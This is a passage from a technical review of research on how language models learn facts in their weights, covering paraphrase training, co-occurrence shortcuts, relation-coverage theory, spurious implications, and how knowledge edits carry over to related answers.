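Later studies got conflicting results on whether paraphrases help. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models on 36 research papers, legal opinions and medical case reports that were too recent to be in the models' earlier training data. Paraphrases helped only models with at least 7 billion parameters, and mainly when each training step used a small batch of text. With larger batches, the other text in the batch already kept the model from overfitting to the repeated document. This may explain why Allen-Zhu and Li, who used small batches, found that paraphrases helped, while a 2024 study with very large batches found that they hurt.

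Rewriting the documents as textbook chapters, blog posts and question-and-answer exchanges worked better than paraphrasing them. These versions explain the material in new contexts as well as changing the words. In a test with large batches, a 7-billion-parameter model initially scored 41% on multiple-choice questions that required an inference from the documents. It scored 42% after training on the originals and paraphrases, and 49% when the rewritten versions replaced some of that text, with the total amount unchanged.

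O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, measured the difference between stating a fact and using it. One of their invented facts is that Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. They asked models whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. A reply that only restated the fact, without answering the question, passed lenient grading but failed strict grading.

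Models trained repeatedly on the same statement scored 26 to 28 percentage points higher under lenient grading than under strict grading. Training on 24 varied examples of each fact reduced the difference to 3 or 4 points. Some of those examples described consequences of the fact, which might have given the models practice at the test. But 24 varied prompts that only asked for the fact or reworded it still reduced the difference from 27.4 points to 5.4. More repetition brought no consistent improvement.

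A fact can also become unusable without disappearing from the weights. O'Neill and colleagues taught a model twenty facts one after another by repeating statements of each, then tested it on the earlier ones. In 54 cases the model failed every question about a fact, yet the sentence stating that fact typically kept 69% of its gain in log-probability from training.

Wu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, found a case where memorising facts by plain repetition helped a model answer questions about them. They had the model memorise facts such as "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross", in which the meaningless token [X] stood for the relation "mother". They then fine-tuned it on a few ordinary questions, which gave [X] a meaning. For a set of 100 facts about authors, fine-tuning on one question about one fact gave 76% accuracy on reworded questions. When fine-tuning used 50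 facts, accuracy was 35% with three passes of memorisation beforehand and 98% with twenty.

One possible reason is that nothing comes between the subject, the token and the answer in these sentences, so the model cannot learn to depend on other facts the way it did with the biographies. The main test also asked for the memorised triple in different words, which made it easier than the test about Zorvathine.

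### Two ways to write the same facts

Statements about a country's capital usually put the two names close together, even when reworded. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) argue in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* that a model can therefore learn that "Copperton" tends to appear with "Andoria" and "capital" without learning that Copperton is the capital of Andoria.

They invented 20 countries with capitals, and made each capital famous for an animal. Then they wrote two sets of texts about these facts:

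- Narrative text states each fact directly in ten wordings, such as "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton."
- Referencing text identifies the answer indirectly. One passage gives four cities a colour each, with Copperton in green, and then gives green as the colour of Andoria's capital. Two other formats are multiple-choice questions whose answer is a letter.

In the narrative text, the association between the words is often enough to predict "Copperton". Once the model has learned this association, further training can improve its predictions very little. To predict "green", the last word of the colour passage, the model has to connect Andoria with Copperton and then find Copperton's colour earlier in the passage.

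To distinguish the two kinds of learning, Zhang and colleagues calculated two ratios:

comparison ratio = P(Copperton after "The capital city of Andoria is") / P(another city after the same words)

negation ratio = P(Copperton after "The capital city of Andoria is") / P(Copperton after "The capital city of Andoria is not")

A model that has learned the fact should score well above 1 on both the comparison ratio and the negation ratio. After training on narrative text, the model had a high comparison ratio but a negation ratio close to 1. "Copperton" was about as probable after "is not" as after "is", so the model's predictions depended mostly on the names rather than on what the sentence claimed. After training on referencing text, both ratios were high.

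The two models also performed very differently on reasoning tasks. These are the results for Llama 3 8B:

| Task | Example | Narrative | Referencing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | Which animal is Copperton famous for? | 100% | 100% |
| Multiple choice | The same question with four options | 58.2% | 98.8% |
| Reverse question | Which city is famous for its lion? | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| Indirect reasoning | Does Copperton's famous animal run faster than Northbridge's? | 65.0% | 84.0% |
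| Two-hop question | Which animal is Andoria's capital famous for? | 38.8% | 92.5% |

A larger model, Llama 3 70B, did not do better with narrative text, answering 35.0% of the two-hop questions correctly, compared with 91.2% with referencing text. The indirect-reasoning task offers only two choices, so guessing would give about 50%. The multiple-choice result is the least informative, because Zhang and colleagues warn that the score is meaningless if training included the matching question format.

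In the referencing text, the true capital and its country still co-occur across many passages more often than the country and any other city do, because the other cities vary at random. The word that the model has to predict changes more clearly, and this may matter more than how often the names appear together.

To find where each model had stored what it learned, the researchers also reset some layers to their original weights. After narrative training, answering direct questions depended mainly on the middle layers, while answering multiple-choice questions depended on the lowest third. When the researchers then reset the upper two thirds of the layers and trained again on the same narrative text, accuracy on two-hop questions rose from 38.8% to 51.2%. This supports the idea that the shortcut had held back further learning, although accuracy was still far below the 92.5% reached after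 training on referencing text.

### A theory of relation coverage

*Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (Xu and Chen, 2025) offers a mathematical explanation of why varied wordings help. It analyses a small model with one layer of attention and a feed-forward network. Each fact in the pretraining data consists of a subject, a relation template and an answer. Relation templates are different wordings of one relation, such as "was born in" and "hails from". Frequent facts appear with several templates and rare facts with only one.

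The model learns to produce the answer from the subject and the template together. A question such as "What is Anya's birthplace?" contains none of the templates from pretraining, so fine-tuning has to teach the model to treat the question format like a template. Fine-tuning does not need to include every fact the model has stored, but the facts it includes must together have appeared in pretraining with enough of the templates to connect the question format to the rest. Xu and Chen call this relation covering.

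Let R be the number of templates in use, K the number that each frequent fact appears with, and n the number of frequent facts in fine-tuning. The error is the share of wrong answers about facts that were in pretraining but not in fine-tuning. The theorem describes two regimes:

Success, if n is large enough compared with R: error ≤ R · exp(−nK² / 2R²)

Failure, if nK / R is below a certain constant: error ≥ a constant greater than zero

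Suppose that n is 1,000, R is 20, and the conditions for success hold. With two templates per fact, the exponent is −1,000 × 4 / 800 = −5, so the error is at most 20 · exp(−5), or about 13%. With three templates, it is at most about 0.03%. With one template, the formula gives 5.7, which guarantees nothing because an error rate can't exceed 1. If R doubles to 40, three templates per fact no longer give a guarantee either. For the same n, a relation that can be expressed in more ways therefore needs each fact stated in more of them.

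The model may still succeed where the theorem does not guarantee success. The theorem leaves its constants unspecified and does not determine what happens between the two regimes. In the failure regime, the model has learned the pretraining text almost perfectly but still answers some questions incorrectly. These answers are hallucinations in the sense of false claims, even though the training text supported the correct answers.

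The proof relies on strong simplifications, including a single relation and token vectors that have nothing in common, so Xu and Chen also tested larger models. They pretrained GPT-2 on facts about films and their directors, and its accuracy on facts outside the fine-tuning set rose with both the number of wordings and the number of fine-tuning facts. Llama-3.2-1B answered 26.4% of questions about capitals correctly after fine-tuning on well-known places and 20.9% after fine-tuning on obscure ones. The Llama result fits the theory but supports it less strongly, because well-known places differ from obscure ones in more than the number of wordings.

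### Where the accounts agree and differ

In all of these accounts, a model can store a fact in a form that works for some prompts and not for others. In both Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies and Xu and Chen's theory, the model fails because its answer depends on cues from the training text that the question lacks. The celebrity result also fits the theory, since a model can learn a question format from well-covered facts and then use it for rarer ones.

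Zhang and colleagues describe a different failure, in which models trained on narrative text answered every direct question correctly and had trouble only when a task required more than recalling the fact. Ten wordings of a fact were enough for direct questions but did not remove the shortcut. This is hard to reconcile with O'Neill and colleagues' finding that varied prompts about a fact also help a model apply it. One difference is that O'Neill and colleagues included questions in training, whereas Zhang and colleagues' narrative text contained only statements.

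Mehri and Schütze ask why a model can extend a new label from Paris to Munich, which requires the two cities to have something in common in the model's hidden states. Xu and Chen's theory explains how a model retrieves an answer it has already stored, but it cannot explain this extension because it assumes that no two subjects resemble each other. Mehri and Schütze do not explain how some relations became linear.

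Allen-Zhu and Li's probes showed that varied text made facts linearly readable at a person's name, so it may also make facts active in Mehri and Schütze's sense. Researchers could test this by pretraining models on the same facts in more and less varied text, then checking whether a new relation built on those facts extends to held-out subjects.

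## Learning that one relation implies another

A model can store "Raul lives in Paris" in a usable form without connecting living in Paris with speaking French. It also has to learn that connection, either in pretraining or from text that gives both facts about a few people. Huang and colleagues tested whether a few people are enough, and whether it matters that the connection makes sense.

### One real pairing and four invented ones

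The researchers fine-tuned models on facts about 100 made-up people. In one version, 20 people lived in each of Tokyo, Beijing, Mumbai, Paris and Berlin. The training text gave everyone's city, but stated the language spoken by only four people in each city. The researchers then tested which language the model would name for the other 16.

Four other versions had the same structure but paired facts that have nothing to do with each other:

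- City and wrong language: the languages swap places, so that people in Paris speak Mandarin.
- Country of birth and programming language: people born in Brazil code in Assembly.
- Profession and colour: everyone in the same profession dislikes the same colour.
- Sport and music: everyone who plays the same sport listens to the same kind of music.

To score a model, the researchers ranked the ten words in a pairing (for example, five cities and five languages) by the probability the model gave each one as the answer, highest first. The score is the expected answer's position in this ranking, counting from 0 and averaged over the test subjects. The expected answer is whatever the pairing predicts, even if the pairing is absurd, so a low score on an invented pairing means that the model readily produces an unfounded claim.

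| Model | City and language | City and wrong language | Country and code | Profession and colour | Sport and music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

Putting the ten words in random order would give an average score of 4.5. A model that had learned only that "codes in" needs a programming language, and guessed among the five languages, would average 2, which is a stricter comparison. Of the 20 results for invented pairings, 17 are better than 2, although OLMo's 1.84 for colours is only slightly better. Four examples per pair were usually enough for a model to extend a meaningless pattern to new people.

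Qwen-2-7B failed most clearly. On wrong languages it did no better than a random order, and its three runs varied widely, with a standard error of 2.33. Pretraining may be part of the reason, since the model had to learn that Parisians speak Mandarin, which contradicts what it had read about Paris. But Gemma-2-9B did the same task almost perfectly, and such a conflict doesn't explain why Qwen-2-7B also did badly on programming languages.

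The scores are also best cases. The results depended strongly on the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights. Huang and colleagues tried six learning rates for each model and pairing and reported the best test score. The table therefore shows that models can learn these pairings from a few examples, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary fine-tuning would have this effect.

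Another test used the names of real people from PopQA, a large collection of factual questions. The researchers paired ten birthplaces with ten sports at random and gave both facts for half of 500 people. Random guessing among the ten sports would score 4.5, and lower scores are better. The models scored between 0.68 (Gemma-2-9B) and 3.30 (Qwen-2-7B), so the effect does not depend on made-up names or very small datasets. Llama-3-8B's score of 2.29 is weak evidence because its standard error was 4.26.

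### A model with one layer

To explain these results, Huang and colleagues analysed a much simpler model, with one layer of attention and no feed-forward network. Its input is a subject, a relation and a marker for the end of the prompt, such as "Raul", "speaks" and the marker. If attention always gives the subject and the relation the same weight, the score of each possible answer is the sum of two numbers from a table W:

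score(answer) = W(answer, subject) + W(answer, relation)

The entries for "speaks" can raise the scores of all languages above those of all cities, but they can't favour French over Japanese, because they are the same for everyone. That preference has to come from the entries for Raul. Training on "Raul lives in Paris" raises his entry for Paris. No training sentence mentions his language, so his entries for French and Japanese could stay equal without causing any errors in training.

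A real transformer uses two matrices in place of W. The value matrix turns a token into a list of numbers, and the output matrix turns that list into changes to the hidden state, which in this small model are the scores themselves. Theorists often merge the two into a single matrix to simplify the mathematics. The merged and separate versions can represent the same functions, because multiplying the two matrices gives the merged one, and any merged matrix can be split into two if the list between them is long enough.

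The two versions learn different things, however. Huang and colleagues trained both on 80 subjects, four for each of 20 pairs. Only one of the four had both facts in the training data. Both versions learned the training data perfectly, but only the model with separate matrices got the missing facts right. In the merged model, the entries connecting test subjects with the missing answers stayed at zero.

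A smaller version with three pairs can be solved with three numbers per token, so the solution can be pictured in three dimensions. Every subject's vector lies in a horizontal plane, and the vectors of people who live in the same city point in the same direction. The vector for "lives in" points straight up and the one for "speaks" points straight down. Adding "lives in" to Raul's vector gives a direction close to that of Paris, and adding "speaks" gives one close to that of French. The model learned Raul's direction from his city alone, but it also gets his language right because his vector points the same way as those of other Parisians.

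### Two measures of size

Many different tables W would fit the training data equally well. Which one the model ends up with depends on gradient descent, the algorithm that adjusts the weights. Huang and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, training moves towards a solution that keeps W small while meeting a fixed requirement for every fact in the training data:

score(correct answer) − score(any wrong answer) ≥ 1

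This difference is the margin. The size of W means something different in each version of the model:

- With a merged matrix, it is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all the squared entries.
- With separate matrices, it is the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values. Each singular value measures the strength of one independent pattern in the matrix. If all the rows are multiples of one row, there is only one pattern, and only one singular value is above zero.

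The nuclear norm arises because training keeps both separate matrices small. For a given product W, the smallest possible value of half the sum of the squared entries of the two matrices is the nuclear norm of W.

The Frobenius norm is smallest when every entry that training does not require is zero. The nuclear norm can shrink when such an entry is filled in, provided that this makes the rows more alike. Let m_train be the number of people per pair with both facts in training, and m_test the number with only one. The theorem then gives the margin for the missing fact:

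Separate matrices: test margin ≥ min(√(m_train / m_test), 1)

Merged matrix: test margin = 0, compared with other answers of the same type

The merged model therefore gives every language the same probability. Huang and colleagues proved that this remains true when the model also learns where to direct its attention, if all its weights start symmetrical. With 20 possible languages, it can never give the right one a probability above 5%.

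### A worked example

The smallest case contains one pair, Paris and French. Alice is the only person with both facts in the training data, and t other people have only the city. Each person gets a row with two numbers, one for Paris and one for French:

Alice: (1, 1)

Each of the t others: (1, x)

The training data fix every number except x. If x is zero, the model has no tendency to connect the others with French. The sum of the squared entries is:

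2 + t(1 + x²)

Raising x can only increase this sum, so the Frobenius norm is smallest at x = 0.

A matrix with two columns has at most two singular values, and the nuclear norm is their sum. Squaring that sum gives the two squares plus twice the product. The two squares add up to the same sum of squared entries as before. For this matrix, the product of the singular values is √t · (1 − x) as long as x is no greater than 1. The result is:

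nuclear norm² = 2 + t(1 + x²) + 2√t · (1 − x)

Raising x now has two effects. It increases the middle term, as before, but reduces the last one, because the other people's rows become more like Alice's. To find the minimum, set the rate of change to zero:

2tx − 2√t = 0

x = 1/√t

When t is 1, this gives x = 1, and the two rows are identical. In general, the minimum is at min(1, 1/√t). For four test subjects it is at x = 0.5:

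| x | Sum of squared entries | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 3.16 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 10 | 3.16 |

The theorem gives the same value, since √(1/4) is 0.5. The experiment with the five language models used the same ratio, with four people who had both facts for every 16 who had one. With one training subject and 100 test subjects, x falls to 0.1. It never reaches zero, so according to the theorem, even a single example creates some preference for French.

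The model can become very confident about a fact that was not in its training data, because the theorem fixes only the proportions between the margins, and the weights keep growing as training continues. When the training margins grow from 1 to 10, a test margin of 0.5 grows to 5, which makes French about 150 times as probable as any other language.

### Why the meaning of the pairing makes no difference

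Replacing Paris with Brazil and French with Assembly doesn't change the numbers. Alice's row is still (1, 1), the other rows are still (1, x), and x is still 0.5 for four test subjects. The numbers record only which facts occur together for which people, not why, so the calculation can't treat a language that people need in their city differently from a programming language that a few of them happen to use.

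The same preference for similar rows produces both the correct answer and the unfounded one. With the merged matrix, the model doesn't output that Raul codes in Java, but only because it can't infer that he speaks French either. Changing how a model generalises would therefore not be enough to remove only the unfounded inferences. The model would also need information about which pairings are likely to be coincidences.

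Pretrained models do have such information, since they were trained on a lot of text about birthplaces and programming, and it seems to have had some influence. Every model scored best on the real pairing, although the one-layer theory predicts no difference between the five pairings. Huang and colleagues suggest that the real pairing is easier to learn because it agrees with what the models learned in pretraining. The models still learned most of the invented pairings.

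It is debatable whether the invented answers are hallucinations. All 20 people in the training data with both facts fit the pairing, so someone who knew nothing about countries or programming could reasonably suspect a rule. Nothing in the dataset contradicts the claim that the next person born in Brazil codes in Assembly, but our knowledge of the world makes it unfounded. The experiment shows that models pick up a real pattern in the data and give too little weight to that wider knowledge.

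### How far the theory reaches

The one-layer model leaves out most of what a language model contains, including the feed-forward network. Its attention is linear, meaning that it lacks the step that turns attention scores into weights adding up to one. All its tokens start out equally unlike one another, so Paris is initially no more similar to Lyon than to Tokyo. The pairings are one-to-one, and the groups are of equal size. The positive result also assumes that attention stays fixed during training, because the mathematics for separate matrices with trainable attention proved too complex.

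In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) object to the explanation itself. They trained models to memorise a large network of points in which many separate paths lead out from one centre, with each link between neighbouring points given as a separate fact. The training data also included full routes to some of the end points, and the models then had to find the routes to others. The models succeeded even on very large networks.

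This would be extremely hard for a model that stored each link separately and had to look links up one after another. The researchers found that the models had instead learned vectors for the points that reflected distances across the whole network, including distances between points that never appeared together in training.

Such an arrangement also emerged when training covered only individual links, without any routes. In the experiment on cities and languages, the nuclear norm determines how the model fills gaps in the table, but a model that only has to memorise a complete list of links has no gaps to fill. Noroozizadeh and colleagues conclude that the preference for a small nuclear norm isn't enough to explain why models organise facts this way, although they don't rule out that it plays some part. They also argue that analysing only two matrices can't show what determines whether deeper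 models store facts as isolated entries or in an organised arrangement.

The objection does not affect the theorem, which concerns a table with gaps, but it suggests that the tendency may be more general than the theorem implies. If memorising "lives in Paris" for many people is enough to give them similar vectors, a model could tend to transfer a trait from one Parisian to another before it has read about anyone's language. However, the evidence for this kind of storage comes mainly from artificial networks of points, not ordinary text.

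### Components that draw consequences

Huang and colleagues trained their small model from scratch, but a language model has already learned from a large amount of text before fine-tuning begins. Feng and colleagues asked what this pretraining contributes. They fine-tuned models on facts such as "John Doe lives in Tokyo" and tested whether the models could complete "The people in the city John Doe is from speak" with "Japanese". The fine-tuning data included no examples of anyone's language, so the connection between Tokyo and Japanese had to come from pretraining.

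Their explanation divides the parts of a model into three groups, which together they call extractive structures:

- Informative components store the new fact. Fine-tuning changes their weights so that "John Doe" leads to "Tokyo".
- Upstream components process the prompt and pass on "John Doe" in a form to which the informative components respond.
- Downstream components take the resulting "Tokyo" and turn it into "Japanese".

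Pretraining has already built the upstream and downstream components, and fine-tuning makes no important changes to them. This would explain how a single sentence about a city can change what a model predicts about a language.

To identify the groups, the researchers combined parts of the model from before and after fine-tuning. They gave a single component its fine-tuned weights and kept the original weights everywhere else. If this made "Japanese" more probable, the component was informative. To find downstream components, they kept a component's original weights but gave it the input it would receive in the fine-tuned model. In practice, they estimated these effects with a faster approximation.

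In OLMo-7B, the informative components for this task were mostly feed-forward networks in the early and middle layers, at the position of the person's name. The downstream components were in the late layers, at the last word of the prompt. Feng and colleagues checked this by keeping some layers fixed during fine-tuning. They scored the model by the average position of the right answer among about 20 options, where guessing gives roughly 9.5.

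| Layers kept unchanged | New fact | Language implied by the city |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| First 24 | 0.00 | 6.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| All | 9.20 | 9.25 |

When only the late layers could change, the model still learned where everyone lived but could hardly use this to infer their language, because it had stored the facts too late in the network for the downstream components to process them. The late layers had to change, however, for another type of implication, in which the new fact comes second in the reasoning. For example, after learning that John Doe is the mayor of Tokyo, the model had to name the mayor of the city that contains the Senso-ji temple. Both tests are two-hop questions, which need two facts joined by a shared entity.

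### The order of the training data

Feng and colleagues also proposed how pretraining builds the downstream components. Suppose a model has already stored the fact that someone lives in Tokyo when it is trained on a sentence saying that this person speaks Japanese. It could memorise the sentence as a separate fact, or it could learn to infer the language from the stored city, a skill that would also apply to other people. If the sentence about the language comes first, there is no stored city to infer from, so the model can only memorise the sentence.

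This predicts that the order of training matters, and the researchers tested the prediction with made-up relations. They assigned a random animal to each of 20 cities, for example the tiger to Tokyo, so that "John Doe dax Tokyo" implied "John Doe wug the tiger". They trained OLMo-7B on both kinds of sentence for 80 people, in one of three orders: facts first, implications first, or everything mixed. Each sentence appeared eight times in every order. They then taught the model only the "dax" facts for 20 new people and tested it on the "wug" implications.

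The model learned the original sentences in all three orders, but it drew the implications for new people much better when the facts came first or everything was mixed. When the implications came first, it could do this only slightly. The connection between Tokyo and tigers is as arbitrary as the one between Brazil and Assembly, so a model can evidently build components for meaningless implications too.

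The explanation predicts no generalisation when the implications come first, but a small amount remained. Feng and colleagues attribute it to an additional mechanism that they could not identify. The preference for similar rows is one candidate. Huang and colleagues' theorem depends only on which facts are in the training data, not on their order, so it would predict some generalisation in either order. But the theorem alone can't explain why the order made so much difference.

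### Transplanting a rule

If the model first learns facts and then learns how to draw implications from them, the second stage of training should contain the rule in a form that can be moved to another model. Feng and colleagues tested this as follows:

1. Train a model on the "dax" facts and save its weights.
2. Continue training it on the "wug" implications and save the weights again.
3. Subtract the first set of weights from the second. The difference should contain the rule that turns cities into animals.
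4. Train another copy of the original model on the same people, but assign them to different cities.
5. Add the difference to the weights of this copy.

John Doe might now belong to Cairo instead of Tokyo. If the difference contains a rule, the model should name Cairo's animal. If it contains only memorised sentences, the model should still name the tiger. For comparison, the researchers also transplanted the weight changes from a model that had trained only on the implications and had never seen the facts. These are the average positions of each answer, with lower numbers meaning a higher probability:

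| Weights | Animal of the new city | Animal of the old city |
|---|---|---|
| No transplant | 9.13 | 8.55 |
| Rule learned after the facts | 1.13 | 3.30 |
| Implications alone | 8.38 | 0.43 |

The transplant from the model that had learned the facts first mostly produced the new city's animal, although the new model had never read a sentence about animals. The comparison transplant mostly produced the old animal, as memorised sentences would. The 3.30 in the middle row shows that the first model had memorised some of the original implications as well as learning the rule.

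The effects were weaker in Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2 7B. In these models, the transplants carried over more of the memorised sentences, and in some settings the order of the data made little difference. As in Huang and colleagues' experiments, the results depended on the learning rate. OLMo-7B learned the facts equally well at two rates but was much worse at drawing implications from them at the higher one.

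In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) also found evidence of a reusable part that is separate from the facts. They trained a one-layer model with a feed-forward network to memorise random one-to-one pairings of subjects and attributes. When they gave the subjects suitable new vectors and left the feed-forward network unchanged, the model immediately worked for entirely new pairings. The vectors held the information about individual subjects, and the feed-forward network had learned a general way to select an answer from them.

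Mehri and Schütze's results suggest that a new rule may also require its starting facts to be linearly readable. Neither the one-layer theorem nor the account of extractive structures includes this condition. The theorem assumes that the city is equally available for every person, and Feng and colleagues used 20 well-known cities.

### A simpler explanation for some cases

Some apparent reasoning may not require a learned rule. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) examined models fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. In many of the cases they studied, fine-tuning had in effect added the same vector to the hidden state for every prompt. This steering vector pushes all the model's answers towards a general concept. Training such a vector directly could also produce the same behaviour.

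A constant vector is a good explanation when the same concept fits all the test questions. It is less clear how it would explain the experiments on cities, where the right answer is French for one person and Japanese for another. The vector changes every prompt's processing in the same way, so the rest of the model would have to supply the differences between people. Still, when a model generalizes beyond its training examples, researchers should check for this simpler explanation before concluding that it has learned an implication.

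### Surnames and nationalities

Real pairings usually have more exceptions than those in these experiments. For instance, many, but not all, people whose surnames end in "-kov" were born in Russia. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) studied the effects of misleading patterns that have exceptions. They call these patterns spurious correlations, in which two features often occur together but one does not determine the other.

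The researchers generated profiles of 20,000 people, each with six attributes such as birth city, university and employer. Each attribute had a probability ρ of being the one assigned to the person's surname, and was otherwise random. At ρ = 0, the surname gave no information about the attributes, and at ρ = 0.9, about nine out of ten people fitted the pattern. They trained models on half of the profiles, using 50 different wordings for each person, and then fine-tuned the models to answer questions.

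The stronger the pattern, the worse the models did at recalling facts about people in their training data. They also answered more questions about people they had never read about, even though fine-tuning had included examples of replying "I don't know" to such questions. Models with a billion parameters were no less affected than those with 100 million. The pattern supplied an answer for every surname, and the models increasingly gave that answer, both in place of facts they had read and when they had none.

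For an unknown person, this is a statistical inference, and at ρ = 0.9 it would usually be right if the person came from the same population. But the model answers with the same confidence when the person is an exception. Methods that look for uncertainty in a model's probabilities or hidden states often detected false answers when ρ was zero, but became much less reliable as ρ increased.

To look for the same effect in existing models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, Wang and colleagues used SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They measured how strongly the names in a question and in the model's answer go together in Wikipedia:

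overlap = articles that mention both / articles that mention at least one

When the overlap was greater, the models rated their answers as more certain and gave the same answer more consistently over ten attempts. This alone does not show a problem, because names that often occur together may also be related in fact. The stronger evidence is that most methods for detecting false answers did barely better than chance where the overlap was greatest in tests on two open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. However, overlap is only a rough substitute for ρ, because it does not distinguish a misleading association from a true one.

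Wang and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for why this is hard to avoid, based on a simple type of learner that predicts from the similarity between examples. A learner that treats a wide range of examples as similar generalises well, but it also becomes confident about new cases that merely resemble old ones. Narrowing that range until almost nothing counts as similar makes it memorise the training data and make no confident predictions about anything else. Its false answers are then very easy to detect, but it can hardly generalise. The merged matrix is similar, since it produces neither the false claim that Raul codes in Java nor the inference that he speaks French.

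## How learning one fact changes related answers

When a model learns that someone has moved from Paris to Indianapolis, it should change its answer about the person's country of residence to the United States and keep its answer about their birthplace. It changes too little if it names Indianapolis as the city but still gives France as the country, and too much if it changes the birthplace as well. It can also change the country to the wrong one, such as India.

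### Predicting country scores from city scores

Peng and colleagues found a way to predict, before any fine-tuning, which answers will change together. They gave Llama 3 models the prompts "X lives in the city of" and "X lives in the country of", replacing X with 10,000 different words. A few of these, such as "Obama", point to a clear answer, but most are words like "Lit" that suggest no particular place. For each word, the researchers recorded the model's scores for 242 cities after the first prompt and for 128 countries after the second. They used half of the words to find a matrix W and a constant b that connect the two sets of scores, and tested the result on the other half:

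country scores ≈ W · city scores + b

W contains 242 × 128 = 30,976 weights, one for each pair of a city and a country. If the weight for Paris and France is 0.5, a one-point rise in the score for Paris goes with a half-point rise in the score for France. Unlike the linear relation map, which turns a subject into an answer, W connects the answers to two questions about the same subject. W describes how the scores vary together, but it does not prove that the model infers the country from the city.

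Two properties of W matter for carry-over:

- Correlation is how closely the predicted scores follow the model's actual scores on the test words. For city to country it was 0.89.
- Precision is how often the largest weights match real pairs. For 42% of cities, the largest weight belonged to the correct country.

A high correlation does not guarantee high precision. Between the prompts "X+1=" and "X+2=", the correlation was 0.93, but no number had its largest weight on the correct partner. A high score for 3 after "X+1=" usually came with a high score for 3 after "X+2=", although if X+1 is 3, X+2 is 4. The model responds to the two prompts in much the same way, so the scores for one are easy to predict from the other, but the implied arithmetic is wrong.

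### When the related answer changes correctly

Peng and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on one fact, such as a new city for X, and checked whether its top answer to a related question was now correct.

| Learned fact → related answer | Correlation | Largest weight correct | Successful carry-over | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City → country | 0.89 | 42% | 53.7% | 0.78% |
| City in English → city in Spanish | 0.70 | 91% | 39.1% | 0.41% |
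| X+1 → X+2 | 0.93 | 0% | 0.0% | 9.09% |
| X+1 → X×2 | 0.73 | 10% | 8.2% | 9.09% |
| Chief executive → company | 0.55 | 9% | 4.3% | 1.00% |
| City in English → city in Chinese | 0.58 | 10% | 2.5% | 0.41% |
| Fruit → colour | 0.48 | 25% | 11.6% | 6.67% |

Carry-over was far above chance only where both correlation and precision were fairly high, and even for cities and countries it failed almost half the time. The only pairs in this comparison with high correlation and low precision come from arithmetic, which may be a special case, so a separate test on parts of names gives better evidence that precision matters. Carry-over succeeded 55.7% of the time when the tokens were complete names, such as "USA", 2% when a token was only one word of a longer name, such as "North" in "North America", and 0% when it was a fragment, such as "Br" in "Brunei". The correlation stayed between 0.85 and 0.87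 in all three cases, but precision fell sharply.

W helps predict carry-over because it also describes how training changes the scores. After a training step on a city, multiplying the changes in the city scores by W gave a good estimate of the changes in the country scores, with a correlation of 0.79. A W fitted to a base model still worked after developers turned that model into a chat model. Larger models had more precise weights for cities and countries, but not for chief executives and companies.

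### Indianapolis and Helsinki

Besides moving residents of Indianapolis to India, the model placed residents of Helsinki in Sweden. These errors have different causes, as the weights show:

| City | Weight for correct country | Weight for country given |
|---|---|---|
| Indianapolis | −0.05 (USA) | 0.15 (India) |
| Helsinki | 0.42 (Finland) | 0.11 (Sweden) |

The weights linking Indianapolis to countries are wrong, apparently because the names "Indianapolis" and "India" look alike. If training raises the score for Indianapolis by 10 points and changes no other city's score, the score for India rises by 1.5 points and the score for the USA falls by 0.5.

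For Helsinki, the weights favour the right country, but Finland had a much lower probability than Sweden before training. The same 10-point rise in the city's score adds 4.2 points to Finland's score and 1.1 to Sweden's, so if Sweden started 5 points ahead, it would still be ahead by 1.9. By this arithmetic, a large enough rise in the city's score would correct the error about Helsinki but make the one about Indianapolis worse.

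A high starting probability can also hide a wrong weight. The model correctly placed residents of Karnataka, an Indian state that the researchers counted as a city, in India, even though the weight for Rwanda (0.56) was larger than the weight for India (0.34). India was still the model's top answer because it was much more probable to begin with.

### The role of the vocabulary

To find out where these correlations come from, Peng and colleagues removed almost everything from a Llama 3 model except the vectors for the tokens in its vocabulary. They replaced the layers with one new feed-forward network, which took the average of the prompt's token vectors as input. They trained this small model on 1,024 pairs of sentences, each pair giving one person's city and country. Then they taught it only the cities of new people and asked for their countries.

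After training on the real pairs, the model answered 97.66% correctly. When the researchers swapped the countries in the training pairs, so that Shanghai went with Japan, Tokyo with France and Paris with China, accuracy fell to 22.66%. When they kept only the first letter of each place name, it was 36.72%. The swapped pairs were just as regular as the real ones, so the difference must come from what the vocabulary vectors already contained. The one-layer theory of spurious implications predicts no such difference, because its tokens all start out equally unlike one another.

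The experiment shows that the vectors can make a real pairing much easier to learn, but it does not show that the full model relies on them in the same way. The small model, which had just trained on explicit pairs, also scored 58.59% for chief executives and companies, while the full model, which had not, scored only 4.3%. Peng and colleagues did not propose a theory of how the correlations form or investigate which training texts produce them.

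### Ripple effects

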